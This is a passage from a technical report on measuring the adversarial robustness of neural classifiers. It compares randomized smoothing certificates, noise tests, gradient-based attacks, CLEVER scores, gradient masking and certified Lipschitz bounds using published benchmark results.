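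For example, suppose f gives the correct label to 99% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, so that R is 0.23. After a change of half that length, the correct label still has at least 88% of the vote. A change of the full length would reduce its share to 50% for the worst possible f, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of f's boundary. No larger radius is safe for every f with the same p_A.

The guarantee covers g, not f. The classifier that fails when 25 numbers all rise is still vulnerable to an attack of length 0.05. But noisy copies almost never land in its failure region, so the vote is nearly unanimous and g keeps its label under any change shorter than 0.58. If an evaluator calculates R from a noise test and then deploys f, the guarantee does not apply to the deployed system. The two classifiers do make the same decisions, however, if f's boundary is flat, and R is then the exact distance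 to the boundary.

Computing the guarantee is slow. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet. Predicting a label without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. Because p_A has to be estimated, they used a cautious lower bound on it, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certified radius was too large. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which cannot exceed about 3.8σ even if all 100,000 receive the same label.

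On ImageNet, the best smoothed classifier for changes of length 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of test pictures, and the best one for length 3 on 12%. A change of length 1 can alter 100 pixels by 25 brightness steps each, out of 255. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes pictures harder to recognise, and ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1. The original classifier also needs training on noisy pictures, since otherwise it labels noisy copies inconsistently and the certified radii shrink. Chen and colleagues used a version of smoothing to certify their safety detector for language models.

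### Cheaper certificates

Much of the work in 2026 tries to avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict how the vote would go from the clean input alone, then subtracts a safety margin set using separate inputs. It runs a network once per picture instead of 10,000 times. On four image datasets, the share of pictures it classified correctly and certified was within 0.84 percentage points of the share under full sampling. After about 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, the method has saved as much computation as its preparation used. However, the main comparison allowed both methods a 25% chance of error, compared with 0.1% for Cohen and colleagues. The guarantee also assumes that later inputs resemble the ones used to set the margin.

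Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, calculate how noise would affect a network's output instead of running the network on noisy copies of the input. To do this, they treat most of the network as linear near the input. Their method reduced the computation needed to certify each input nearly tenfold, and made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. It also removes the need to train on noisy pictures. The paper offers a theoretical justification for the certificates, but the calculation relies on an approximation meant for small perturbations. If the network is far from linear within the range of the noise, the estimated vote could be wrong.

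The approach that needs the least computation gives up the guarantee for individual inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the full certificate with a quick check on a single noisy copy. It tunes the check so that, averaged over future inputs, the chance of it approving a prediction that an attacker has flipped is at most 5%. On ImageNet, for changes of length 0.14, the check certified 56% of pictures, compared with 70% for full sampling. It needed 51 runs of the network per picture, 50 of them to choose the label, while full sampling needed 2,000. For changes of length 0.5, the check certified 29% of pictures and full sampling certified 55%.

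Because the 5% limit is an average, the error rate can be higher for rare classes or unusual inputs. An average limit may be acceptable for monitoring many ordinary inputs, but it is poorly suited to defending against an attacker who can pick the inputs where the check is weakest.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried the check on RoBERTa, a small language model they had trained to sort news articles into four topics. Full sampling certified 89% of articles against an attacker who inserts one token and 15% against an attacker who inserts five. The quick check certified 71% and 4.5%.

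## Do image classifiers that resist noise also resist attacks?

Image classifiers that resist attacks usually resist noise too, but many that resist noise have no resistance to attacks. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images, and training on randomly noisy images both make a classifier steadier under noise, but only adversarial training reliably makes it much harder to attack.

### What each kind of training improves

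Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. Both kinds of training raised the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, and both increased the average distance to the nearest misclassified image that an attack could find. Noise training raised the noise level more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. These results support a link between resisting noise and resisting attacks, but they come from very few networks.

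*PRBench* (Zhang and colleagues) covers 229 networks, spanning 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. It measures resistance to noise by randomly perturbing each test picture 100 times and counting how often the network keeps the correct label. It measures resistance to attacks with several searches that follow the network's gradients. One of them, Auto-Attack, combines different attacks so that a weakness in any one matters less. For most datasets, adversarial training changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

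The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns cover only pictures that the network labels correctly without noise, while the Auto-Attack column covers all test pictures.

| Training | Correct on clean pictures | Correct under noise of 0.03 | Correct under noise of 0.12 | Correct under Auto-Attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0.0% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0.0% |
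| Most harmful random changes (CVaR) | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| Standard adversarial training (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% |
| Adversarial training adapted for noise (AT-PR) | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% |

Training on uniform noise reduced the failure rate under noise of 0.03 from 2.4% to 0.9%, but Auto-Attack still defeated the network on every picture. Standard adversarial training reduced the noise failure rate to 0.4%, and the network withstood Auto-Attack on 46% of pictures. The advantage of adversarial training was much larger under noise of 0.12, four times the limit used in training.

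Even the ordinary network looks stable in a noise test. Almost 90% of the pictures it labelled correctly kept their label in at least 99% of trials, so an evaluator who knew only this could easily mistake the network for a robust one.

The pattern also holds on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes instead of ten. Adversarial training raised ResNet-18's accuracy under noise of 0.12 from 22% to 89%, and its accuracy under Auto-Attack from 0% to 23%. Training on uniform noise raised accuracy under noise to 41% but left accuracy under Auto-Attack at 0%.

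Noise training did moderately improve resistance to attacks in Ford and colleagues' experiments. One likely reason their result differs from that of *PRBench* is that they trained with more noise. Their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.4, more than ten times the 0.03 limit in *PRBench*. The two studies also measure different things. The distance to the nearest failure can grow but stay below the attack's limit, and the attack then still succeeds on every picture.

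Adversarial training lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 pictures by 11 percentage points and took about ten times as long as training on uniform noise. Its benefits also carried over only partly to new pictures, as the network was 25 points less accurate on test pictures than on its training pictures under a 20-step gradient attack. Even so, Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that developers may have little practical need for separate methods aimed at noise, because good adversarial training already improves resistance to it.

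In these results, resistance to attacks is a good sign of resistance to noise, but the reverse does not hold. ViT-Large, a large network trained on other data and then given only ordinary training on CIFAR-10, kept the correct label on 99.30% of copies with noise of 0.03. A ResNet-18 with one form of adversarial training did almost as well, at 99.27%. But Auto-Attack defeated ViT-Large on every picture, while the ResNet-18 withstood it on 48%.

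### Correlations in a mixed pool of models

*PRBench* reports Auto-Attack results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under ten training methods, including the five in the table above. Across the ten networks, accuracy under noise of 0.08 and accuracy under Auto-Attack have a Pearson correlation of 0.85, so the points lie fairly close to a straight line. This looks like good evidence that noise tests predict resistance to attacks.

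But the correlation comes mostly from a gap between two groups. The three networks trained without attacks score poorly on both measures, and the seven trained with attacks score well on both. The noise test separates the groups, but an evaluator could also do that by asking how the developer trained each network. The test is much less useful for choosing between networks in the same group.

The next table shows this for eight architectures. It gives Spearman correlations between accuracy under noise of 0.08 and accuracy under Auto-Attack, calculated for this comparison from Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. The middle column includes every training method with an Auto-Attack result for that architecture, which is ten methods for the first three architectures and seven for the others. The last column includes only the five or six standard forms of adversarial training.

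| Architecture | Mixed pool | Adversarial training only |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | −0.49 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0.51 | −0.14 |
| VGG-19 | 0.55 | −0.14 |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.45 | −0.50 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| ViT-Small | 0.38 | −0.70 |
| ViT-Base | 0.38 | −0.70 |
| ViT-Large | 0.88 | 0.70 |

All eight correlations are positive in the mixed pools, but six become negative when the networks without adversarial training are excluded. Each correlation in the last column is based on only five or six networks, and none differs clearly from zero. These results do not support using noise tests to rank adversarially trained networks, though they also do not establish that the tests rank them backwards.

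Comparing architectures trained with the same method also shows no consistent relationship. Across the five transformer networks in the lower part of the table, the correlation is 0 for standard adversarial training and ranges from −0.60 to 0.97 for the other four forms.

Clean accuracy explains part of the pattern. Among the six adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, those with higher clean accuracy tended to do better under noise (a rank correlation of 0.89) and worse under Auto-Attack (−0.71). The most accurate network classified 88% of pictures correctly without an attack and 45% under Auto-Attack, while the least accurate classified 74% and 48%. A method that gives up clean accuracy for resistance to attacks can therefore do worse on the noise test.

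Scoring noise and attacks differently does not explain the negative correlation. If the attack score, like the noise score, covers only pictures that each network initially labels correctly, the ResNet-18 correlation becomes −0.77.

In other pools, clean accuracy can create a positive correlation where there would otherwise be none. Suppose one network labels 60% of clean pictures correctly and another labels 90%. Noise makes each network mislabel 1% of the pictures it had labelled correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel half of them, so the two are equally robust on those pictures. But if the evaluator scores both tests over all pictures, the first network gets 59.4% under noise and 30% under attack, while the second gets 89.1% and 45%. In a pool of such networks, the two scores would be perfectly correlated, even though the networks differ only in clean accuracy.

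Similar networks are also hard to rank because they differ so little. The six ResNet-18 networks have accuracies between 96.7% and 97.9% under noise of 0.08, and between 44.8% and 49.1% under Auto-Attack. Small differences in curvature, or in how a network spreads its weight over the pixels, could easily change their order. Paiton and colleagues' measurements of decision boundaries suggested that noise might compare similarly trained networks more fairly than differently trained ones. These results do not support that over this narrow range, though it may be true when the networks' distances to failure differ widely.

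An evaluator could test for this problem by reporting the correlation separately for each training method, among models with similar clean accuracy. If the correlation disappears, the noise test adds little information beyond what is in the training records.

### Random search with 700,000 tries

A noise test with 100 trials per picture misses rare failures. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with up to 700,000 random perturbations of each picture, counting a picture as a failure if any of them changed its label. Even with this many trials, the random search found far fewer failures than attacks of the same size, except when the size limit was large.

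If a picture passes all 700,000 trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its noise failure rate is below about four in a million, but an attack of the same size may still succeed.

Rossolini was mainly interested in the opposite inference, from attacks to noise. He wanted to know whether a successful attack had found an isolated failure or whether many similar perturbations would also cause one. To measure this, he added random noise to the attack's direction and counted how often the result still caused a failure.

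Let v be the attack's direction, scaled to length 1, and let D be the number of values in the picture. The procedure draws Gaussian noise z with standard deviation 1 in each value, forms

κv + z,

and rescales the result to the same size as the attack. The share of these perturbations that change the label is the directional risk. When κ is 0, the perturbation is pure noise. As κ grows, it becomes more and more like the attack.

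The noise z has a typical length of √D. Under the l2 norm, the fraction of the final perturbation that lies along the attack's direction is therefore about

κ/√(κ² + D).

Rossolini suggests κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point that is still close to random noise. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, κ is then about 20, which puts about 5% of the perturbation's length along the attack's direction, compared with about 0.26% for a typical random perturbation. At κ = 388, the share would be 71%.

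He compared existing attacks with a new, noise-aware attack designed to find broader regions of failure. At each step, the new attack follows gradients averaged over several random perturbations close to its current direction, so it favours directions in which nearby perturbations also cause failures. The table below gives the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 20-step projected gradient descent as the existing attack.

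| Size limit | Attack | Attack success | Directional risk at the reference κ | κ needed for a risk of 25% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 20-step gradient | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | Noise-aware | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 20-step gradient | 100% | 3.1% | 165 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | Noise-aware | 99.5% | 17.8% | 26 |
| l2, 1.0 | 20-step gradient | 99.9% | 5.3% | 68 |
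| l2, 1.0 | Noise-aware | 95.7% | 12.8% | 31 |
| l2, 2.0 | 20-step gradient | 100% | 6.9% | 56 |
| l2, 2.0 | Noise-aware | 97.3% | 26.6% | 19 |

The 20-step attack succeeded on nearly every picture, but when perturbations kept only a small part of its direction, just 1.5% to 6.9% of them caused a failure. The noise-aware attack raised this rate to 10.6% to 26.6% and succeeded on only slightly fewer pictures. The drop in success was larger on ViT-B, a transformer network, where the noise-aware attack succeeded on 78% of pictures at the smallest l-infinity limit, compared with 99.7% for the 20-step attack.

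Directional risk depends on how close each image is to the decision boundary, as well as on how broad the region of failure is. Suppose the boundary is flat and the attack points straight at it. Under the l2 norm, with κ = 56, each perturbation of an ImageNet-sized image has about 14% of its length along the attack's direction, and this share barely varies between samples. For any one image, then, either almost all the perturbations cross the boundary or almost none do. An average risk of 25% would mean that about a quarter of the images were close enough to the boundary to cross it with a seventh of the attack's length. Comparing two attacks on the same network and images is safer than comparing two networks, because each image's distance to the boundary is the same for both attacks.

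An attack can be too strong to test whether noise sensitivity predicts vulnerability. On all four ImageNet networks that Rossolini tested, the 20-step attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of pictures under the l-infinity limits. These success rates were so close that no noise test could predict which network was more vulnerable. To find out whether noise ranks such networks correctly, an evaluator would need to limit the attack to smaller changes or measure the smallest change that makes each network fail.

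### Between the average and the worst case

Noise tests and attacks sit at opposite ends of a range. Rice and colleagues (2021), whose work Rossolini cites, proposed measures that cover the range between them by taking different norms of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. If ℓ is the loss under a random perturbation, a norm of this kind has the form

(E[ℓ^q])^(1/q),

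where E is the average over perturbations. With q = 1, this is the average loss. As q increases, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the worst case matters.

Suppose a network fails on one random perturbation in a million, and the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The measure is 0.000001 for q = 1, about 0.25 for q = 10 and about 0.87 for q = 100. It approaches 1 as q grows, because a failure exists. Raising q gives rare failures more weight, but an evaluator who estimates the measure from 1,000 random trials will probably see no failure and so get zero for every q.

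*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey et al., 2022) used a similar idea for training. Its method, which Zhang and colleagues included in *PRBench*, minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the most harmful fraction of random perturbations. CVaR is the ordinary average when that fraction is 100% and approaches the worst case as the fraction shrinks towards zero.

In *PRBench*, CVaR training drew 20 random perturbations for each training picture. If a failure occurs once in a million perturbations, 20 draws have about a 0.002% chance of including it. The results are consistent with this limitation. ResNet-18 did slightly worse under noise after CVaR training than after training on uniform noise, although CVaR training took about 20 times as long, and it still failed on every picture under Auto-Attack.

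The CVaR network classified 42% of pictures correctly under a ten-step gradient attack, 33% when the attack had 20 steps, and none under Carlini and Wagner's attack, another gradient-based method. The first two attacks evidently missed failures, so an evaluator who used only the ten-step attack would have concluded that training on harmful noise gave substantial worst-case protection.

AT-PR, the adapted form of adversarial training in the first table, finds rare failures by running five attacks from different starting points. It then trains on the failure surrounded by the largest region in which every perturbation causes a misclassification. Of the ten ResNet-18 networks, the one trained this way did best under noise of 0.08, but it was the weakest against Auto-Attack of the seven trained with attacks. Even among methods that search for failures, training on those that cover more of the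 space does not necessarily protect best against the worst one.

### Noise tests as a check on defences

A noise test can still be useful when a defence appears to stop attacks. Some defences hide or distort the gradients that attacks follow, so the attacks miss failures that still exist. Noise tests do not use gradients, so hiding the gradients does not improve a classifier's result on these tests.

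Ford and colleagues tested several published defences for ImageNet classifiers on images with Gaussian noise. One defence compressed each picture as a JPEG file, another reduced the number of brightness levels, and another randomly resized the picture and padded its edges. Other researchers had already found that these defences did not truly improve robustness to attacks, and none of them improved accuracy under noise either. If the developers had run this easy test, they would have had a warning that their attack results overstated the defences' robustness.

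Passing a noise test is much weaker evidence about a classifier's resistance to attacks than failing one. The *PRBench* networks trained on uniform noise did clearly better than ordinary networks under noise but gained nothing against Auto-Attack. A defence that improves noise results therefore still needs to be tested against a strong attack designed for it.

Relying on a noise test can also lead an evaluator to reject a defence that works. Ford and colleagues tested a well-known adversarially trained network for the MNIST digits and found that the training had improved its resistance to small changes chosen to fool it, but not its accuracy in noise. They attribute this to the shape of the network's decision boundary, which is too far from flat for the usual link between accuracy in noise and distance to the nearest error to hold.

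MNIST is also an exception in *PRBench*, where the result depends on the kind of noise. At the largest noise setting, which went beyond the changes used in training, the adversarially trained network kept the correct label on 97.8% of copies with uniform noise, compared with 83.5% for the ordinary network. With Gaussian noise, the ordinary network did better, at 92.5% compared with 90.4%. A network trained on Gaussian noise scored over 99% with either kind.

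Results on other kinds of random damage can also differ from results on attacks. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark of 15 common kinds of image damage, such as blur, fog and loss of contrast. On CIFAR-10, both adversarial training and noise training improved average accuracy but lowered it under severe fog and loss of contrast. Under the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate and the ordinary network 86%. Someone who had tested only contrast would have concluded that adversarial training made the network less robust.

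The way noisy pictures are stored can change the result. One ImageNet network trained on noise was 57% accurate when researchers added the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise directly, but only 10% accurate on the benchmark's published copies of the same pictures, which were saved as compressed JPEGs. The two versions look almost identical to a person. Noise scores from different evaluators are therefore comparable only if the evaluators prepared the pictures the same way.

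## Can local sensitivity measures replace an attack?

Local sensitivity can come much closer to the worst case than a failure rate under noise does. Most random perturbations don't change the label, but nearly all of them slightly change the scores that determine it, and those changes show how steep the scores are. A failure rate ignores this information. But an attacker can exploit the steepest slope anywhere within reach, which sampling can miss and a defence can hide.

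### What random changes reveal about one output

Suppose a model has a single score whose gradient at the input is g. A small change δ to the input moves the score by about g·δ, the sum of each input number's slope times its change. Among changes of length 1, the largest possible movement is ‖g‖, the length of the gradient, which an attacker achieves by changing the input in the direction of g.

A random direction u of length 1 moves the score much less. On average, only 1/d of its squared length lies along the gradient in d dimensions, so

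E[(g·u)²] = ‖g‖²/d.

An evaluator can therefore estimate the gradient's length by nudging the input in many random directions, averaging the squared changes in the score, multiplying by d and taking the square root. The two-input classifier from the first section has weights 3 and 4, so its squared change averages 12.5. Multiplying by d = 2 gives 25, and the square root is 5, which is the exact length of the gradient. Dividing the margin of 10 by 5 gives the correct distance to the boundary, 2.

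The number of directions needed to estimate the gradient's length does not grow with the size of the input. With 200 directions, the typical error is about 5%, even for an ImageNet-sized image. If the boundary is flat, that is enough to estimate its distance. An evaluator who only counted failures on the same image would practically never see one, even with noise ten times as large as the attacker's change.

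This method requires access to the scores, not just the labels. An evaluator who also has the network's weights doesn't need it, because one backward pass gives the gradient directly.

### Why the average fails for several outputs

With several outputs, the slopes form a matrix J called the Jacobian, with one row for each output. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, listed from largest to smallest, describe how far the outputs move when the input moves by length 1 in each of a set of perpendicular directions. The most that an attacker can move the outputs is σ₁. Under random directions, the average squared movement is

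E[‖Ju‖²] = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/d.

The square root of the sum in brackets is the Frobenius norm of J. Noise measures this norm, while an attack exploits σ₁ alone.

Suppose two models each have four inputs and four outputs, the first with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and the second with (2, 0, 0, 0). The squared singular values add up to 4 for both, so the average squared movement under random noise of length 1 is 1 for both. But an attacker can move the second model's outputs twice as far as the first's. The average doesn't show that noise of this length always moves the first model's outputs by exactly 1, while it moves the second's by anything from 0 to 2, depending on its direction.

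The average can also rank models in the wrong order. An attacker can move the outputs of a model with singular values (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) by only 1.5, but its average squared movement is 2.25, so it looks more sensitive than the second model.

The error is limited because the Frobenius norm is at least σ₁ and, for k outputs, at most √k times σ₁. For a classifier with ten labels, rescaled noise therefore overstates the largest output change from a small perturbation by a factor of at most 3.2.

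Evaluators can find σ₁ itself with the power method. They start from a random direction, multiply it by J and then by J's transpose, rescale the result and repeat. Each round amplifies the component along the most sensitive direction more than the others, until the result points almost entirely in that direction. This is already a small optimised search, although it only covers changes small enough for the slopes to stay constant.

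For a classifier, the gap between two scores matters more than the total change across all of them. Raising every score equally, for example, does not change the label. The margin between the current label and one wrong label can be treated as a single output, so the simpler single-output calculation applies to each wrong label separately.

### From slopes to a safe distance

The gradient at an input describes only its immediate surroundings, and the slope may be much steeper a short distance away. Suppose the current label leads each other label j by a margin mⱼ, and the slope of that margin never exceeds Lⱼ within a distance R of the input. Within this distance, the margin cannot reach zero until the input has moved at least mⱼ/Lⱼ. The nearest failure is therefore at least as far away as the smallest of R and the ratios mⱼ/Lⱼ.

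Finding the exact value of Lⱼ, the local Lipschitz constant, is NP-hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed estimating it from samples. Their score, CLEVER, takes four steps for each wrong label:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the input and compute the length of the margin's gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest length, and repeat for 500 batches.
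3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima. This is one of only three families that the maximum of many independent samples can settle into, and the only one of the three that must have a finite upper end. That upper end is the estimate of Lⱼ.
4. Divide the margin by the estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The lowest score over all wrong labels estimates a distance within which no attack can succeed.

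The distribution fitted the maxima well for at least 93% of the pictures in every experiment. But a good fit does not rule out a steep region too small for the samples to hit. The sampled points were also almost 5 away from the picture, because the experiments used a radius of 5 and nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface. The strongest attack changed the labels of ImageNet pictures at average distances below 1, much closer than the samples.

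CLEVER also takes a lot of computation. Each batch took between 2.9 and 8.9 seconds on ImageNet networks, so 500 batches take between 24 and 74 minutes for one picture and one wrong label. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually gave a similar score, but even 50 batches need 51,200 gradients, while the strongest attack ran for 1,000 iterations. CLEVER is attractive mainly because it does not depend on the success of any particular attack.

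Using gradients does matter. An older method estimates the steepest slope from pairs of random points, dividing the difference in score by the distance between them. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and randomly chosen wrong labels, it put the nearest failure at 2.50 on average, although an attack had found failures at 0.37. CLEVER, which uses gradients, gave 0.15. The older method underestimates the slope because two random points differ in a random direction, so the slope between a typical pair is only about 1/√d of the gradient's length, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, that is about 1/55.

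### How well CLEVER ranks networks

Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with attacks on 11 networks and concluded that they agreed well. The table gives Spearman correlations, calculated for this report from their l2 results, between the average CLEVER score and the average distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack. The columns differ in which wrong label the attack aimed for.

| Networks | Random label | Least likely label | Runner-up label |
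|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 11 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 (4) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| MNIST (4) | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| ImageNet (3) | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The high correlations in the first row come largely from differences between datasets, since failures are much further away for MNIST digits than for photographs. Within a dataset, CLEVER ranked the CIFAR-10 networks well but not the MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, it gave a higher score to a network whose defence increased the attack distance and a lower score to one whose defence reduced it. For random labels, the three ImageNet networks had attack distances within 9% of one another, so their order means little. Each group has only three or four networks, so none of these correlations is precise.

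The score is also unreliable as a safe distance, because it sometimes exceeds the distance to a known failure, which a true lower bound could never do. For an MNIST network with bounded ReLU units, whose outputs stop rising at a fixed limit, the average score for random labels was 2.57, but the attack found failures at an average distance of 1.92. The score was also too high for 23% of pictures on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, although Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small. On the other two ImageNet networks, it was too high for only 2% of pictures.

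### Hidden gradients

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that a trivial modification can give a vulnerable network a perfect CLEVER score. His example rounds every input number to one of 255 levels per unit before passing it to the network. People can hardly see the difference, and an attacker can still move a number from one level to the next. But the rounding function is flat everywhere except at the jumps between levels. Random points almost never land exactly on a jump, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER scores the network as if its output were constant.

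The theory behind CLEVER does not cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which it does cover. The ramps can be as narrow as the designer likes. If each ramp takes up one 100-billionth of a step, 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 picture have less than a 2% chance of including even one pixel value on a ramp. An evaluator who knew the true slope could calculate a valid safe distance, but the slope is so steep that this distance would be close to zero.

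Gradients can also vanish by accident. Some network units flatten out at extreme values, and a computer may round their tiny slopes to zero. Goodfellow pointed out that CLEVER estimates a bound but does not prove one. His main objection was that it gives no warning when gradients vanish this way, so an evaluator cannot tell a robust network from one whose gradients are useless.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they intended their CLEVER score for network designers, who know how their system processes an input. CLEVER uses the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients. It also samples many points, so some are likely to fall outside a small flat patch around the input. If the network has a known rounding step, they apply the rounding when running the network but ignore it when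 computing the gradient, which works because the rounded image is almost the same as the original.

They tested the remedy on DenseNet-121 with 100 ImageNet images. One version of the network reduced each colour channel from 8 bits to 3, and another compressed the images as JPEGs.

| Processing before the network | Runner-up label | Random label | Least likely label |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.142 | 0.356 | 0.447 |
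| 3 bits per colour | 0.102 | 0.262 | 0.347 |
| JPEG compression | 0.115 | 0.278 | 0.363 |

Neither step raised the CLEVER score, so hidden gradients did not inflate this estimate of robustness. The remedy answers the staircase example only if the evaluator knows the staircase is there, so CLEVER can still fail silently. It also comes from research on breaking defences that hide their gradients, so an evaluator who uses it has already done much of the work of designing an adaptive attack and could run that attack instead.

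Counting failures under noise can expose some of these defences, but *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) looks for a more direct sign of the problem, which is generally called gradient masking. It treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and aims to measure it without designing a new attack for each network.

The reply to Goodfellow also introduced a version of CLEVER that uses curvature. It starts from the actual gradient at the input and samples only how quickly that gradient can change. If the margin is m, the gradient has length b and the curvature is never more than a, the label is safe up to a distance of

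(−b + √(b² + 2am))/a.

For the two-input classifier, m is 10 and b is 5. If its score could have a curvature of up to 1, the safe distance would fall from 2 to 1.71. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the two versions gave similar averages, both between about 14% and 26% of the distance at which an attack succeeded.

### Certified bounds

Proving an upper limit on the slope avoids the risk of missing a steep region. The simplest way to get such a limit is to multiply together the largest singular value of each layer's weights, but the result is usually far too large. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) obtains tighter limits for a ball around a given input. It calculates, layer by layer, the range of inputs each unit can receive within the ball, which limits the unit's slope. For example, a ReLU unit has slope 0 for negative inputs and slope 1 for positive ones, so its slope is known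 if its input stays positive throughout the ball. The method then solves a small optimisation problem for each layer to combine these limits.

The next table compares its most accurate variant with the gradient at the centre of the ball, for three untrained networks with five inputs and 128 units per layer. A value of 1 means the bound is exact. Values above 1 may partly reflect steeper slopes elsewhere in the ball.

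| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 39 | 6 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1/5 | 6.9 | 6 × 10⁷ | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1/25 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 1/125 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 1/3,125 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bound is nearly perfect in a small enough ball. For a deep network, the bound still holds when the ball grows beyond a certain size, but it is too loose to give an evaluator a useful guarantee.

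The running time grows roughly in proportion to depth. On the largest network tested, which had 70 layers of 120 units, the most accurate variant took 24 minutes on a laptop. The fastest took 3.4 seconds but gave a much looser bound. All the networks were fully connected (every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next). CLEVER's estimate is not guaranteed, but it runs on full-sized ImageNet networks of other designs.

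Xu and Sivaranjani also checked whether their bounds agree with attacks. They trained two small MNIST networks, one normally and one with a penalty on the Jacobian, and attacked both at eight distances from 1/256 to 1/2. The network with the penalty had a lower average bound and a lower failure rate at every distance. The bounds therefore agreed with the attacks, but two networks give only one comparison. The comparison also leaves out the margin, so a penalty that merely shrank every score would have lowered the bound without moving the decision boundary. Only the lower failure rate shows that the penalty did more than shrink the scores.

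### Training for low sensitivity

The penalty in that experiment, Jacobian regularisation, adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian to the training loss. Computing the whole Jacobian would take one backward pass per output, so the method instead takes the gradient of a randomly weighted sum of the outputs, which takes only one. With suitably scaled weights, the squared length of this gradient equals the squared Frobenius norm on average. Training therefore reduces the quantity measured with random noise. This also lowers the upper bound on σ₁, but only at the training inputs, not throughout the region an attacker can search.

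Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to control. Their attention layers decide how much each part of the input draws on every other part, and the slope of standard attention has no upper limit over all possible inputs. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the slope near a given input, which depends on how attention is distributed. The paper targets a part of this limit that is largest when attention is split evenly between two places, and small when attention is spread evenly over many places or concentrated on one. Its penalty, JaSMin, pushes attention towards these less sensitive patterns.

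They applied the JaSMin penalty while training ViT-B, an image transformer, on CIFAR-100 and on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, they used the power method to measure the largest singular value of the Jacobian of almost the whole network at every test image. JaSMin reduced this value considerably. The table shows accuracy with no attack and under three attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 2/255. The numbers after JaSMin identify versions of the penalty.

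| Dataset and training | No attack | One gradient step | Four gradient steps | Auto-Attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 91.1% | 46.6% | 27.5% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, JaSMin 0 | 88.8% | 48.3% | 32.6% | 3.6% |
| Imagenette, ordinary | 98.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% | 6.9% |
| Imagenette, JaSMin 30 | 97.1% | 68.7% | 48.2% | 10.6% |
| Imagenette, JaSMin 70 | 96.4% | 66.3% | 46.0% | 12.0% |

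Lower sensitivity was associated with only slightly better resistance to Auto-Attack. On CIFAR-100, the network was still less than 4% accurate under the attack, compared with 23% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Some of the gain against the four-step attack may come from weaker gradients, because JaSMin favours attention patterns that pass on little of the gradient such an attack follows.

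The Imagenette results also show that the ranking of the networks depends on the attack. The ordinary network does best against one gradient step, JaSMin 30 against four steps, and JaSMin 70 against Auto-Attack. A sensitivity score can match at most one of these three rankings. Auto-Attack is the strongest of the three attacks, so its ranking is the best guide to worst-case robustness.

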